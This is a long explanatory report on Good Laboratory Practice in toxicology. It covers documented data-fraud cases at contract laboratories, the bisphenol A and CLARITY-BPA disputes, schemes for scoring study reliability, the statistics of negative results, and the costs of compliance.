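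BfR's *Animal welfare provisions and Good Laboratory Practice* (2020) attributed the accusations about data to the media and said that the German states were responsible for monitoring GLP. According to Ctgb's *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), the national authorities assessing the weedkiller glyphosate for the European Union said in March 2020 that the alleged fraud was "only a suspicion". They promised to reject LPT's studies if fraud was proven or there were serious doubts about the laboratory's reliability. Serious doubt is a lower standard than a criminal conviction, and a sensible one for a regulator that has to decide whether to rely on a study.

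Some of LPT's studies had supported the previous assessment of glyphosate. According to PAN Europe, at least one in seven of the regulatory studies in the dossier behind the 2017 re-approval came from LPT. If the allegations were true, regulators would have had to work out what evidence remained without LPT's studies, as they did after the fraud at IBT.

The sanctions against LPT mostly concerned matters other than data fabrication. Local authorities withdrew the operating licence of its site at Mienenbüttel, where they suspected breaches of animal welfare law. Cruelty Free International's *LPT laboratory has operating licence removed* reported that the authorities also questioned the company's reliability, and that 185 dogs, 36 cats and 17 monkeys were still at the site. The accusations of fabrication centred on another site, Neugraben, which tested on mice and rats. It closed for about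 half a year before a Hamburg court let it reopen, to the dismay of Cruelty Free International. Neither the closure nor the reopening established whether the laboratory's earlier data were sound.

LPT was certified under GLP throughout the period in question. If the German authorities inspected it at about their average rate, they would have visited five or six times between 2005 and 2019. If a dead rat had been replaced, an employee who removed the body would know, but inspectors would have had difficulty noticing, because the cage would hold the right number of animals and the weights would be those of a healthy rat.

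### Copied data in studies of medical devices

FDA's recent cases are better documented. They concern contract laboratories that do biocompatibility testing, which checks whether the materials in medical devices harm the body. In February 2024 the agency warned device makers, in *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions*, about an "alarming trend" of submissions with invented or copied data, including from numerous laboratories in China and India. The warning covered device testing in general, some of it outside GLP, but the inspections that followed concerned GLP studies, including tests for skin allergy in guinea pigs, fever in rabbits and damage to cells.

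Inspectors arrived at Mid-Link, a laboratory in Tianjin, six days after the warning. They noticed that many animals in the same study had gained exactly 0.5 grams between weighings, according to FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024). The laboratory's president and a study director agreed that this was impossible. The director explained that when the balance would not settle, technicians took the previous day's weight and added something to it. Mid-Link's internal investigation had reached a similar conclusion. The study director had not noticed the pattern, and the false weights had gone into the final report.

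FDA later compared Mid-Link's reports with one another and found cell tests from different dates with identical or nearly identical results, and different groups of guinea pigs with the same sets of starting weights. FDA said in a February 2025 letter that it would reject all data from the laboratory's studies until Mid-Link resolved the problem. In the letter, FDA did not invoke the formal disqualification procedure in Part 58, though the effect on device makers is much the same. FDA also did not give the GLP status of each copied study, but the copied studies include kinds of test that the GLP inspection had covered.

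SDWH, a laboratory in Suzhou, had a similar history. Inspectors visited it in March 2024, and that September FDA sent warning letters to both laboratories. The letters cited violations of the GLP regulation (Lenz, 2025, *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns*). In May 2025 FDA rejected all of SDWH's data too, after finding guinea pig results it considered "highly improbable", according to MedTech Dive.

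The most detailed record is of a third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei, also in Suzhou. FDA announced its inspection on 27 December 2024 and arrived on 6 January 2025. FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025), the warning letter that followed, reports that nine guinea pig studies under four study directors contained the same six pages of photocopied source data, including the technicians' signatures. In seven studies of materials implanted in rabbits, staff had photocopied the observation sheets and changed only the week number and date. Templates for the final reports already contained results and conclusions.

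Many of the ordinary GLP safeguards had also failed. Of 26 studies the inspectors asked about, 14 were missing from the master schedule. The archivist and the head of quality assurance admitted adding documents to the archive index after hearing that FDA was coming. Although the laboratory had ten days' notice, it had guinea pigs in cages without water bottles, and the veterinarian said the animals got their water from cabbage.

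In July 2025, FDA sent a warning letter to another device-testing laboratory (*Jiangsu Kerbio Medical Technology Group Co*, 2025). GLP laboratories therefore did receive warning letters that year, although none of them are among the ten that the law firm Hogan Lovells counted.

FDA then analysed the reports that CCIC Huatongwei's clients had submitted and set out the results in a 51-page letter to the laboratory in June (FDA, 2026). In the seven implant studies, which involved 84 rabbits and 560 implantation sites, staff had recorded no tissue reactions, bleeding or infections. In more than 100 reports on guinea pigs, the animals had gained 36% to 68% less weight than healthy ones should, yet staff had recorded "no abnormal signs". Some guinea pigs in different studies had the same weights as each other both before and after the test, and a few of those also had the same identification number.

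CCIC Huatongwei blamed poor training and a pathologist who had since resigned. It suggested that guinea pigs raised in similar conditions would grow alike, and also that poor care might explain their weights. It said staff had signed, dated and photocopied forms before using them "to improve operational efficiency". FDA found none of these explanations adequate. Some of the documents the laboratory sent in its defence came from SDWH, whose own data FDA was already refusing. FDA rejected all of CCIC Huatongwei's studies until the laboratory addressed the problems.

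All three laboratories appear in FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) dates the notice to 25 June 2026. Rejecting a laboratory's data also harms the device makers, because FDA cannot rely on that data to authorise their devices.

### How a false study passes inspection

The table compares what inspections found with what else brought each case to light.

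| Laboratory | What inspectors found | What else exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Craven | The Justice Department's announcement mentions no inspection finding | A whistleblower and, by one account, an industry task force |
| LPT | The laboratory kept its GLP certification while the alleged fraud went on | An employee's footage and a television investigation |
| Mid-Link | Animals that had all gained exactly 0.5 grams | Identical results in reports from different dates |
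| SDWH | Failures of oversight and animal care | Improbable guinea pig data |
| CCIC Huatongwei | Photocopied observations and signatures | Identical weights and tissue findings in different reports |

An inspector auditing a study mostly checks whether its records agree with one another, so a made-up weight can pass every check if the technician wrote it on a signed and dated sheet. Mid-Link's final report could match the raw data exactly and still be false, because the technicians had invented some of that data.

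Forgers can easily make records agree when the same few people write all of them, but it is harder to invent numbers that vary as measurements of living animals do. Most of the forgers' mistakes at the device-testing laboratories were failures to reproduce this variation. Someone added the same amount to several weights or copied an old page instead of inventing a new one, though each page might have looked normal on its own.

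One pair of guinea pigs with the same starting and final weights is weak evidence of fraud. CCIC Huatongwei said that its guinea pigs weighed between 300.0 and 330.0 grams at the start. If all 301 possible readings are equally likely, and the final weight can also take 301 equally likely values, two particular animals would share both weights about once in 90,600 comparisons. A group of 1,000 guinea pigs contains 499,500 possible pairs, so an honest laboratory should expect five or six matches.

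The chance that animals 1, 2 and 3 in one study would all match the animals with the same numbers in another is about 1 in 740 trillion. Real weights cluster around an average, so coincidences are somewhat more common than this, but not nearly common enough to make copying an unlikely explanation.

This calculation requires reports from many clients, and the regulator is often the only outsider with enough of them. A device maker sees only its own report, in which the guinea pigs' weights may look reasonable. FDA acknowledges that a company may find it hard to know whether a laboratory has copied data from an unrelated submission, but it still expects companies to catch obviously impossible results. A government inspector can compare several studies, as FDA's team did in Suzhou, but one who audits only a single study would miss data copied from another.

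The device cases therefore suggest that inspection can detect some fraud. FDA's inspectors found the 0.5-gram gains and the photocopies months before the agency sent its letters about duplicated results. But they may have known what to look for, since they arrived at Mid-Link within a week of FDA's public warning. A routine inspection would probably have missed more skillful forgery.

### What the required records still achieve

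Defenders of GLP can reply that a laboratory without these rules would have had less to forge. It could have sent FDA only a table of weights. Under GLP, CCIC Huatongwei also needed dated observation sheets, signatures, tissue slides, and records of where its animals came from, and each of these gave someone another chance to notice a contradiction.

The rules also made the forgery easier to prove. FDA could point to identical handwritten slash marks on sheets from different weeks, which it could not have done with a typed summary. The study directors had signed the copied pages, so the laboratory could not put all the blame on a pathologist who had left. Because GLP requires prompt, dated entries, signing forms in advance was itself a violation, and FDA could refuse the data without first finding out what each technician had intended. At Craven, too, the false notebooks gave investigators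 something specific to ask employees about.

Missing records can count against a laboratory. CCIC Huatongwei had kept no tissue blocks in its GLP archive, and for its fever tests in rabbits it had kept only handwritten copies of an electronic instrument's readings, so there were no originals that could help clear it. The surviving records most useful for detecting fraud are probably those the forger does not control, such as an animal supplier's invoices or an instrument's locked data files.

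How much these safeguards deter forgery depends on how carefully someone checks. Producing months of observations took little effort with a photocopier, and a person with a spreadsheet could easily have generated weights that appeared to vary naturally. GLP also let the laboratory's own quality assurance staff check the work, and in Suzhou the company conceded that those staff were unfamiliar with the GLP regulations. The safeguards are more useful once someone suspects fraud than for raising the suspicion, which at Craven and LPT seems to have required a person willing to talk.

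### Why the rate of fraud is unknown

Nobody can use the known cases to estimate how common fraud is, because a successful forgery looks like an honest study. Those cases come disproportionately from forgers who were careless or whose colleagues reported them.

Inspection figures do not show how common fraud is. Suppose that 1% of the roughly 7,000 studies EPA may receive in a year were fraudulent, that the agency chose its 179 audits at random, and that an audit of a fraudulent study had a one-in-five chance of exposing the fraud. The audits would include about 1.8 fraudulent studies on average and expose about 0.36 of them. EPA would find no fraud in roughly seven years out of ten, so a year without findings could include dozens of fraudulent studies or none.

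In practice, regulators choose laboratories to investigate because of a tip or a strange result, rather than at random. This is a good way to catch fraud, but a high rate of fraud among laboratories already under suspicion would be weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

FDA's statement that it was seeing more unreliable data has the same limitation, because the agency gave neither the number of false reports nor the number it had examined. Fraud may have increased, FDA may have become better at finding duplicates, or both. The CCIC Huatongwei case suggests that some of the fraud was old, since the copying went on for several years and FDA already had more than 100 of the laboratory's guinea pig reports when it objected to them.

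To get a better estimate, a regulator would have to pick finished studies at random and have another laboratory re-examine the stored slides or samples. Even that would miss some frauds. If staff at LPT replaced a dead rat with a living one, as they were accused of doing, the archived slides would come from the replacement rat, and re-examining them would not reveal the swap.

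## What compliance shows about a study, and what it does not

Honest staff who follow every GLP rule can still produce a misleading study. Their records make the study traceable, but it is scientifically valid only if the experiment can answer its intended question. A valid safety study needs animals susceptible to the kind of harm being tested for, suitable doses, and measurements that would detect the harm if it occurred.

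Suppose a contract laboratory working under GLP tests whether a chemical that imitates the hormone oestrogen harms rats exposed to it in the womb. The laboratory uses a strain of rat that hardly reacts to oestrogen. Its staff sign every sheet, the quality assurance unit inspects the critical phases, and an auditor can trace every number in the report. The chemical seems to have no effect, but these rats might have stayed healthy even if it would harm people, so the result is poor evidence of safety.

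A university laboratory tests a chemical on a sensitive strain of rat, assigns the rats to groups at random, and has someone examine the tissue without knowing which rats were in which group. It finds damage, and two other laboratories later find the same. The original records are a student's notebook and some spreadsheets that nobody checked against it, and the chemical's batch number is missing. An auditor could not reconstruct this study, but the finding is probably still right, because three laboratories are unlikely to have made the same mistake unless they shared a faulty material such as contaminated feed.

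### The dispute over bisphenol A

Toxicologists have argued for almost 20 years about a real case of this kind, bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans. Small amounts get into food, and BPA weakly imitates oestrogen. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS, 2021) reports that a national survey in the early 2000s found BPA in the urine of almost all Americans. By 2008, hundreds of the roughly 1,000 articles on BPA had reported harm to animals or cells at low doses. FDA and EFSA nevertheless considered ordinary exposure safe, relying mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies.

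Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, argued that the agencies had mistaken good record-keeping for good science. GLP, they wrote, does not specify the quality of the design or the sensitivity of the measurements. Academic scientists with US government grants have to compete for funding, pass peer review and face attempts by other laboratories to repeat their work. The group considered independent repetition the real test of reliability, and GLP studies rarely undergo it. They objected to regulators using GLP to decide which data counted, but did not want to abolish it for industry's studies. Several of the group's 36 scientists, including vom Saal, had done some of the research that the agencies had set aside.

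Myers and colleagues cited a three-generation rat study from 2002, directed by Rochelle Tyl of the research institute RTI International, as an example of a well-documented study in the wrong animal. It used the CD-SD rat, which they said needs at least 50 micrograms of the synthetic oestrogen ethinylestradiol per kilogram of body weight per day to show the effects in question. Women who take the contraceptive pill get about 0.3 micrograms per kilogram, less than a hundredth as much.

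They also criticised two older GLP studies in mice for their positive controls. A positive control is a group of animals given a substance known to cause the effect, to show that the test can detect it. Both studies used the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilbestrol, which had no effect in either. A government expert panel had rejected both studies as unusable.

Tyl (2009) replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that government scientists had detected the effects of ethinylestradiol in the same general type of rat, and that a strain's sensitivity varies by tissue, so none is the most sensitive overall. She also disputed what the failed positive controls meant. The two mouse studies were attempts to repeat a finding by vom Saal's laboratory, which had reported enlarged prostates in groups of six or seven mice exposed to BPA before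 birth. Vom Saal had recommended the dose of diethylstilbestrol, and nobody had since reproduced its effect on the prostate. The controls could therefore have failed because the mice were insensitive or because the dose has no effect on any mouse.

The argument over Tyl's later mouse study, published in 2008, was about a similar question. Its positive control was the natural hormone estradiol, mixed into the feed to give roughly 100 micrograms per kilogram a day. Myers and colleagues pointed out that BPA is often about 1,000 times weaker than such hormones. A test that needs this much estradiol to show an effect would therefore miss the effects of BPA at doses below 10 to 100 milligrams per kilogram, which is far above what people consume. Tyl replied that estradiol is weaker when eaten than when injected, and that a tenth of the concentration had already increased uterus weight in young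 females.

That reply leaves two conclusions open. If mice react to about 10 micrograms of estradiol and BPA is 1,000 times weaker, they would react to BPA only at about 10 milligrams. This could mean that BPA is too weak to matter at ordinary doses, as Tyl's results suggested, or that the test was too insensitive to tell. Myers and colleagues cited another laboratory's mice, which reached puberty early at a dose of 20 micrograms of BPA. Tyl noted that larger studies had not reproduced such findings. More complete records would not settle which conclusion is right.

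Records mattered in a dispute about the animals' ages. Myers and colleagues had called the control mice's prostates suspiciously heavy, at more than 70 milligrams compared with about 40 elsewhere. Tyl answered that prostates grow with age. But vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, pointed out that she had given the mice's age as about 14 weeks in her 2008 article, 24 weeks in testimony to an FDA hearing and 18 weeks in her 2009 reply. They called for experts to review the original data.

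A GLP laboratory should be able to answer such a question from its breeding records. In her reply, Tyl used the dates of mating and birth to correct the age of another group from 16 weeks to 16 to 19 weeks. But GLP's checks apply to the laboratory's final report, and readers of the journal had seen only the article, which can still contain an error even if the records behind it are good.

A fire about three years before the mouse study had released BPA into the laboratory. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) also suggested that leftover BPA might have affected all the animals, including the controls. Such contamination could hide a difference between the groups, but they offered no measurements from the mice in the study to show that it had.

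### What each side credited to GLP

Five American trade associations, including those of the chemical and pesticide industries, also defended GLP. In *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009) agreed that GLP should not be the sole criterion for using a study, but wanted GLP studies to carry more weight. Regulators can obtain all the records of a GLP study and recalculate the results, whereas a journal's reviewers normally see only a summary of the methods and results, not the raw data. In a later letter, *Good Laboratory Practices*, Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010) denied wanting to exclude academic studies in advance.

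Both sides accepted in principle that regulators should consider every relevant study, but a rule that gives GLP studies more weight can have nearly the same effect as excluding the others. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies*, another article critical of the agencies, said that FDA and EFSA promised to use all the available data and then relied on a few GLP studies.

Both sides also attributed to GLP things that the Test Guidelines and the study plan determine. Becker and colleagues credited it with adequate group sizes, and Tyl with assured sensitivity, while Myers and colleagues blamed it for outdated measurements. A laboratory could use the newest molecular method under GLP if it planned, validated and recorded the work properly. Myers and colleagues also overstated the case when they wrote that GLP specifies nothing about technicians' skills, since GLP requires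 suitable training and records of that training.

The trade associations had a good argument that the numbers in a GLP report are the ones staff observed. Peer review gives less assurance of that. Tyl cited a prominent paper on mixtures of hormone-like chemicals. Its senior author withdrew it because nobody could repeat the result, and investigators later found that someone had fabricated the data. But Myers and colleagues had the better argument about the sensitivity of the rats, which access to raw data does not improve.

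### The CLARITY-BPA programme

American government agencies tried to resolve the dispute by having both kinds of scientist study the same animals. The programme, CLARITY-BPA, brought together FDA, NIEHS, the National Toxicology Program and 14 university laboratories. FDA's toxicology research centre ran the core study under GLP and bred all the rats. The university researchers, some of whom had signed the article by Myers and colleagues, received siblings of the rats in the core study, or tissue from them.

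Five groups of rats got BPA, at 2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day. Two others got ethinylestradiol as a positive control, and another got only the liquid used to carry the chemicals. Staff began dosing pregnant rats by stomach tube on the sixth day of gestation. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* explains that staff then dosed the pups directly from birth because little BPA passes through the mother's milk. Some rats got BPA only until weaning at 21 days, while others got it for up to two years.

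The design addressed many complaints about earlier academic work. Staff assigned the animals at random, checked the purity of the BPA and measured how much was already in the feed. The university researchers did not know which group each sample came from. They used at most one male and one female from each litter for any one measurement, because littermates resemble each other and counting them as independent would overstate the sample size.

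The core study concluded that its data "do not suggest a plausible hazard" at the lower doses. It said that some changes at 25,000 micrograms, in the females' reproductive organs and the males' pituitary glands, might be due to BPA. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Report on the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights* (2021) shows that the university results were more mixed.

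| Organ or system | What the university laboratories reported |
|---|---|
| Brain | Changes in gene activity from the day after birth, no effect on anxiety, and some evidence of poorer spatial learning in females at 2,500 micrograms |
| Heart | More frequent and more severe heart muscle disease in exposed females at 21 days |
| Mammary gland | Changes in development, with a break in the pattern between 25 and 250 micrograms |
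| Ovary | Fewer egg follicles at 2.5 and 250 micrograms |
| Prostate | No cancer from BPA alone, but greater susceptibility when oestrogen followed later in life, most of all at 2.5 micrograms |
| Immune system | 45 of 1,160 measurements differed from the controls, and the researchers thought an effect on adult immunity unlikely |
| Testis and sperm | Little or no effect in 90-day-old rats at the doses used in the core study |
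| Thyroid | No effect of BPA on thyroid hormones, in a strain whose thyroid system seemed to react unusually |

Some significant differences arise by chance, so a list of them can mislead. The researchers found 45 in 1,160 immune comparisons. If BPA did nothing and they used the usual 5% threshold, about 58 would be expected by chance. Measurements from the same animal are related, so the number due to chance could vary widely, but the total is not evidence of a general effect.

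### Rival readings of the same rats

The sharpest disagreement is over effects that appear at a low dose but not at higher ones. In the core study, females that got the lowest dose until weaning had more mammary cancers than the controls. The FDA scientists discounted this because the higher doses did not have the same effect. Toxicologists usually expect harm to increase with dose, and a study with hundreds of comparisons will produce some isolated differences. The core study's statistical tests on tissue changes did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

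Many hormone researchers do not expect such a steady increase, because a large dose can trigger responses that cancel the effect seen at a small one. The university laboratory that studied mammary glands found its largest effects at low doses and considered the cancers consistent with that pattern. EFSA's *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (2021) warned that many earlier BPA studies had only two or three dose groups, too few to establish such a pattern with confidence. CLARITY-BPA had five dose groups, but the scientists still disagreed about what the pattern meant.

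Their joint report does not integrate the findings, because its authors could not reach a consensus. John Bucher, who helped start the programme, told NIEHS that the results suggested studies done to current guidelines might miss some hazards, especially from hormone-disrupting chemicals. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, said the core study "resoundingly confirms" the absence of health effects at typical exposures. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* (2021) also found no consistent low-dose effects in the core study, and stressed that ethinylestradiol had clearly affected the rats, so the test could detect an oestrogen.

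Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025), in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, went further and argued that even the highest dose had caused no harm. They were affiliated with Exponent, a consultancy, and Covestro, a plastics manufacturer. They had to explain, for example, why ovaries averaged 136 milligrams in one top-dose group but 157 in its controls. They suggested that the controls' ovaries were unusually heavy, since those in another control group averaged 140. That may be right, but they chose this comparison after seeing the results, and an equally motivated critic could choose one that suggested harm.

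Differences in record-keeping cannot explain much of this dispute. The two sides gave the same doses to closely related rats from the same colony, but examined the rats at different ages and measured different things. They also disagree about whether a change in gene activity counts as harm, and whether to believe an effect that does not increase with dose. A GLP inspector could not answer either question.

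### EFSA's 2023 limit and the response

In 2015, EFSA set a temporary limit for BPA of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The European Commission later asked it to reassess BPA and to include both parts of CLARITY-BPA in the evaluation, according to EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023). EFSA then lowered the limit 20,000-fold, to 0.2 nanograms. It based the new limit on an academic experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which very low doses of BPA increased the number of Th17 cells in mice, a type of white blood cell involved in inflammation.

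*What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* gives EFSA's 2015 estimate of the average adult's intake from food as 0.129 micrograms per kilogram a day. That was about 3% of the old limit but is 645 times the new one. EFSA concluded that BPA in food was a health concern, and at the end of 2024 the European Commission banned it from most materials that touch food.

Other authorities did not accept the new limit. The European Medicines Agency objected, arguing in part that BPA had not affected Th17 cells in CLARITY-BPA. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), which defends EFSA, replied that nobody in the programme had measured those cells. Germany's BfR proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's. According to Badding and colleagues, regulators in North America, Australia and Asia consider current dietary exposure safe.

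If nobody measured Th17 cells, CLARITY-BPA does not directly contradict Luo's result. But the programme did test for immune effects, at higher doses than Luo used, and found none that increased with dose. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (2024) argues that regulators should be able to commission a new, larger experiment when results conflict like this. Most European regulators only evaluate studies that others have done. Repeating Luo's experiment would be more useful than arguing further about whether the original followed GLP, especially since such a large change in the limit depends on his result.

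### Scores for reliability

Regulators who have to sort hundreds of studies often use a scoring system. In 1997, Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, three scientists at the chemical company BASF, proposed the best-known one, which has four categories.

| Klimisch category | Typical study |
|---|---|
| 1, reliable without restriction | It follows a recognised test guideline or a closely comparable method, preferably under GLP |
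| 2, reliable with restrictions | It departs from the guideline or has none, usually without GLP, but is well documented and scientifically acceptable |
| 3, not reliable | It uses an unsuitable method or test system, or its documentation is not convincing |
| 4, not assignable | Too little detail is available to judge it, as with a short abstract |

A study can reach category 1 without GLP, and regulators commonly accept category 2 as well. But when two studies conflict, the one in category 1 has an advantage that may come from its paperwork. In the example of the two laboratories, the contract laboratory's study would probably go into category 1. An assessor who knew that the strain hardly reacts to oestrogen could move it to category 3 because the test system was unsuitable, but the scheme gives little guidance on how to discover such a problem. The university study would go into category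 2 at best, or category 4 if the journal had cut most of the methods.

Critics have complained that the Klimisch scheme rewards compliance and leaves too much to the assessor's judgment. Klimisch and his colleagues did separate relevance (whether a study suits the question) from reliability, but a busy assessor can easily mistake the reliability score for a rating of the whole study.

Later schemes use more specific criteria. SciRAP, which Swedish researchers developed in the 2010s, has assessors judge the reporting of an animal study separately from its design and conduct. For instance, they check whether the article states the strain of rat, and then whether that strain was suitable. The contract laboratory's study would do very well on reporting and badly on design, and a regulator could see both results. CRED, a scheme for tests on wildlife, likewise has separate lists of criteria for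 reliability and relevance.

Separate scores still require judgement. For example, assessors have to know which strains react to oestrogen, and experts disagree about that. If assessors add all the answers into one total, many minor strengths can outweigh a flaw that ruins the experiment. It also matters who does the scoring. *Qualichem In Vivo* (2014) tested its tool on two influential BPA studies, including Tyl's 2002 rat study. Of the 64 scientists invited, 13 took part, nine from academia and four from safety agencies.

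There are many tools for assessing risk of bias and other aspects of a study's methods. One review covered 30 of them, and Beck, Becker and colleagues (2014) still criticised it in *Instruments for Assessing Risk of Bias and Other Methodological Criteria* for overlooking established methods. Using a different tool can change which study looks better, so a regulator should choose one before seeing the results.

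### Competence in a named method

GLP inspectors check that staff have suitable training and follow their procedures, but they do not certify a laboratory's competence at a particular measurement. Laboratories can have that competence assessed under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors who know the field, and the accreditation lists the tests they found the laboratory competent to perform. For example, a laboratory could be accredited to measure lead in drinking water but not pesticides.

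ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its methods work when its own staff use them, to estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, and to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Suppose an organiser sends 20 laboratories the same rat serum, which contains 50 nanomoles of thyroxine per litre. If one laboratory reports 38, it has to find out why. A GLP inspector might see only that the laboratory had measured 38 and recorded it correctly, unless the method's validation records revealed the error.

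In other respects GLP requires more than accreditation, including a study plan, a study director and a quality assurance unit. An accredited laboratory may process thousands of routine samples without any of these. Accreditation therefore suits repeated measurements, while GLP suits a long experiment that combines many kinds of work. Some laboratories have both, but accreditation alone does not entitle a study to Mutual Acceptance of Data.

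Neither standard would have settled the argument over the CD-SD rat. An accredited laboratory can be highly competent at a test that does not suit the question, and the assessors have no duty to choose a better test for the sponsor.

### Why a negative result needs more support

Arithmetic supports FDA's view that a technically bad study may establish the presence of a hazard but never its absence, at least when the study is bad because it is insensitive. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 chemicals are harmful, and that a weak test detects 30% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. It would flag 30 harmful chemicals and 45 harmless ones. A flagged chemical would have a 40% chance of being harmful, up from 10% before the test. A chemical that passed would still have a 7.6% chance of being harmful, so passing would be very little evidence of safety.

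The reasoning fails if the bad work also creates false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rose to 30%, the test would flag 270 harmless chemicals along with the 30 harmful ones, and a flagged chemical would have the same 10% chance of being harmful as it had before the test. Contaminated feed can cause false alarms, as can a pathologist who knows which animals got the chemical, or a researcher who takes many measurements and publishes only the striking ones. Tyl listed several alarming academic findings that other laboratories could not repeat. FDA was right to take notice of a positive result from a poor study, but "establish" was too strong. Such a result is a good reason to repeat the experiment properly.

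A negative result from an excellent study has limits too. If none of 20 rats in a dose group develops a tumour, the true rate at that dose could still be almost 14%, by the usual 95% standard. With 50 rats, it could still be about 6%. These figures apply only to the strain, dose and period tested. No single study can establish that a chemical is harmless, though a good one can show that a large effect is unlikely.

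To rely on a negative result, a regulator needs to know that the animals received the dose, that staff looked for the harm competently, and that these animals would have shown it. GLP records can provide much of the evidence for the dose and the staff's work. Evidence that the animals would have reacted has to come from a positive control or from earlier research on the strain. Testers face a similar problem when an AI model fails a dangerous capability test.

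The thyroid researchers in CLARITY-BPA gave some rats propylthiouracil, a drug that suppresses the thyroid, as a positive control. It cut their thyroxine by 80%, as expected. That drop should have disturbed the developing brain, but the researchers saw few effects in males and none in females. BPA caused no thyroid effects, and they concluded that this negative result was difficult to interpret because the strain seemed to react differently from other rats.

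## What compliance costs and who can afford it

A sponsor pays for GLP whether or not the study is informative. The added cost is hard to estimate because GLP requires a lot of work that a careful laboratory would do anyway, such as checking the balance before weighing the rats.

### Where the money goes

Much of the cost is staff time. The quality assurance unit inspects studies but produces no data that the laboratory can sell. Other staff write and revise SOPs, train new technicians and record the training. The laboratory also has to validate its computer systems, run an archive for years after the client has paid, and sometimes replace instruments that have no audit trail.

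GLP also slows changes to methods. Suppose a chemist learns halfway through a study of a better way to measure thyroxine. In a university laboratory she could try it the same afternoon. Under GLP, someone has to validate the method, management has to approve a new SOP, and the study director has to sign an amendment to the study plan. These steps make it harder to switch methods just because the first results were unwelcome, but they also encourage laboratories to keep using old methods.

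### A contract laboratory's estimate

At the 1979 briefings, someone asked how the new rules had affected the cost of toxicology studies. FDA had no estimate of its own, so it passed on one from the president of a large contract laboratory. The president said that a chronic rat study, which lasts for much of the animals' lives, had cost about $80,000 three years earlier and now cost closer to $250,000. The president attributed half of the increase to GLP, 30% to the use of more animals and 20% to inflation.

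The price had risen by $170,000. GLP accounted for about $85,000 of the increase, or a third of the new price. The extra animals accounted for $51,000 and inflation for $34,000.

This is weak evidence. It comes from one unnamed person who sold such studies and had a reason to blame the government for high prices. The regulation took effect only in June 1979, so the figure probably includes the one-time cost of preparing for it. The split is also somewhat arbitrary, because inflation raises the price of the additional animals and paperwork too. And the old price may have been too low, since honest laboratories were then competing with fraudulent ones such as IBT.

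### What FDA decided it could do without

In 1984 FDA estimated that its proposed cuts to GLP requirements would save $12.9 million a year on quality assurance, $6.2 million on study plans and $5.6 million on the handling of test and control items. The total of $24.7 million averages about $52,000 for each of the 475 laboratories on FDA's list, though some of the savings would have gone to sponsors. FDA called its estimates imprecise.

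The table lists some of the requirements that FDA dropped or relaxed in the final rule of 1987.

| Earlier requirement | FDA's reason for changing it |
|---|---|
| Characterise the test item fully before the study | Many products fail early safety tests, and characterising them can cost far more than the tests |
| Treat the control animals' ordinary feed and water as control items, with reserve samples and stability tests | Other provisions already cover the quality of feed and water |
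| Justify the choice of test system in the study plan | This is a scientific matter, and the plan is a plan of work |
| Give proposed start and completion dates in the study plan | Each change of schedule needed a formal amendment |
| Inspect every phase of every study, and long studies every three months | A few thorough inspections are more effective than many quick checks |
| Set aside separate areas for sick animals | A laboratory may prefer to kill them |
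| Keep blood, urine and the specimens from mutation tests | They are fragile or add little to the safety assessment |

Most of the 33 comments on the proposal supported it, but some commenters persuaded FDA to keep rules it had meant to drop. FDA kept the quality assurance unit's regular status reports after commenters warned that managers with little interest in quality could otherwise ignore problems. It also kept the study director's duty to make sure someone verifies the data.

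FDA refused some further cuts that commenters requested. One commenter wanted to stop putting expiry dates on stable solutions such as water and saline, but FDA required a date on every bottle. Others objected to keeping each test item's container until the end of the study, even when empty. FDA conceded that this was inconvenient, especially for small laboratories, but kept the rule because its inspectors had seen laboratories lose track of test materials after moving them between containers.

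The actual savings were probably smaller than FDA had predicted. FDA expected more than half of them to come from quality assurance, but it abandoned one of its main proposed cuts there. Laboratories with foreign customers also had to follow the OECD Principles, which still require a study plan to give proposed dates and explain the choice of test system.

### FDA's estimates since 2016

FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies; Proposed Rule* (2016), the economic analysis of the quality system that FDA later abandoned, is more detailed than the 1979 estimate but covers only what the proposal would have added to the cost of the existing rules. FDA expected this to be between $34.4 million and $69.3 million a year, or about $15,700 to $31,600 for each of 2,193 sponsors. It assumed that laboratories would pass all their costs on to sponsors.

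FDA's economists estimated costs by multiplying the number of tasks by the hours each would take and the cost of labour. The largest item was documenting the sponsor's approval of study plans and amendments. Each approval would take 15 minutes of a manager's time and 45 minutes of a clerk's, at a cost of about $48. With 2,193 sponsors and 100 approvals each, the total was $10.5 million a year. The work would have taken 219,300 of the roughly 906,000 hours that FDA expected everyone involved to spend on record-keeping each year.

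FDA estimated that writing ten new standard operating procedures would cost each laboratory between $13,000 and $28,500. It based the hours on a 2007 study of food manufacturers, whose procedures may be simpler. The upper estimate of yearly costs is exactly double the lower one, which suggests a rough allowance for error. FDA expected the proposal to produce better data but could not put a value on the benefits, so it could not show whether they justified the costs.

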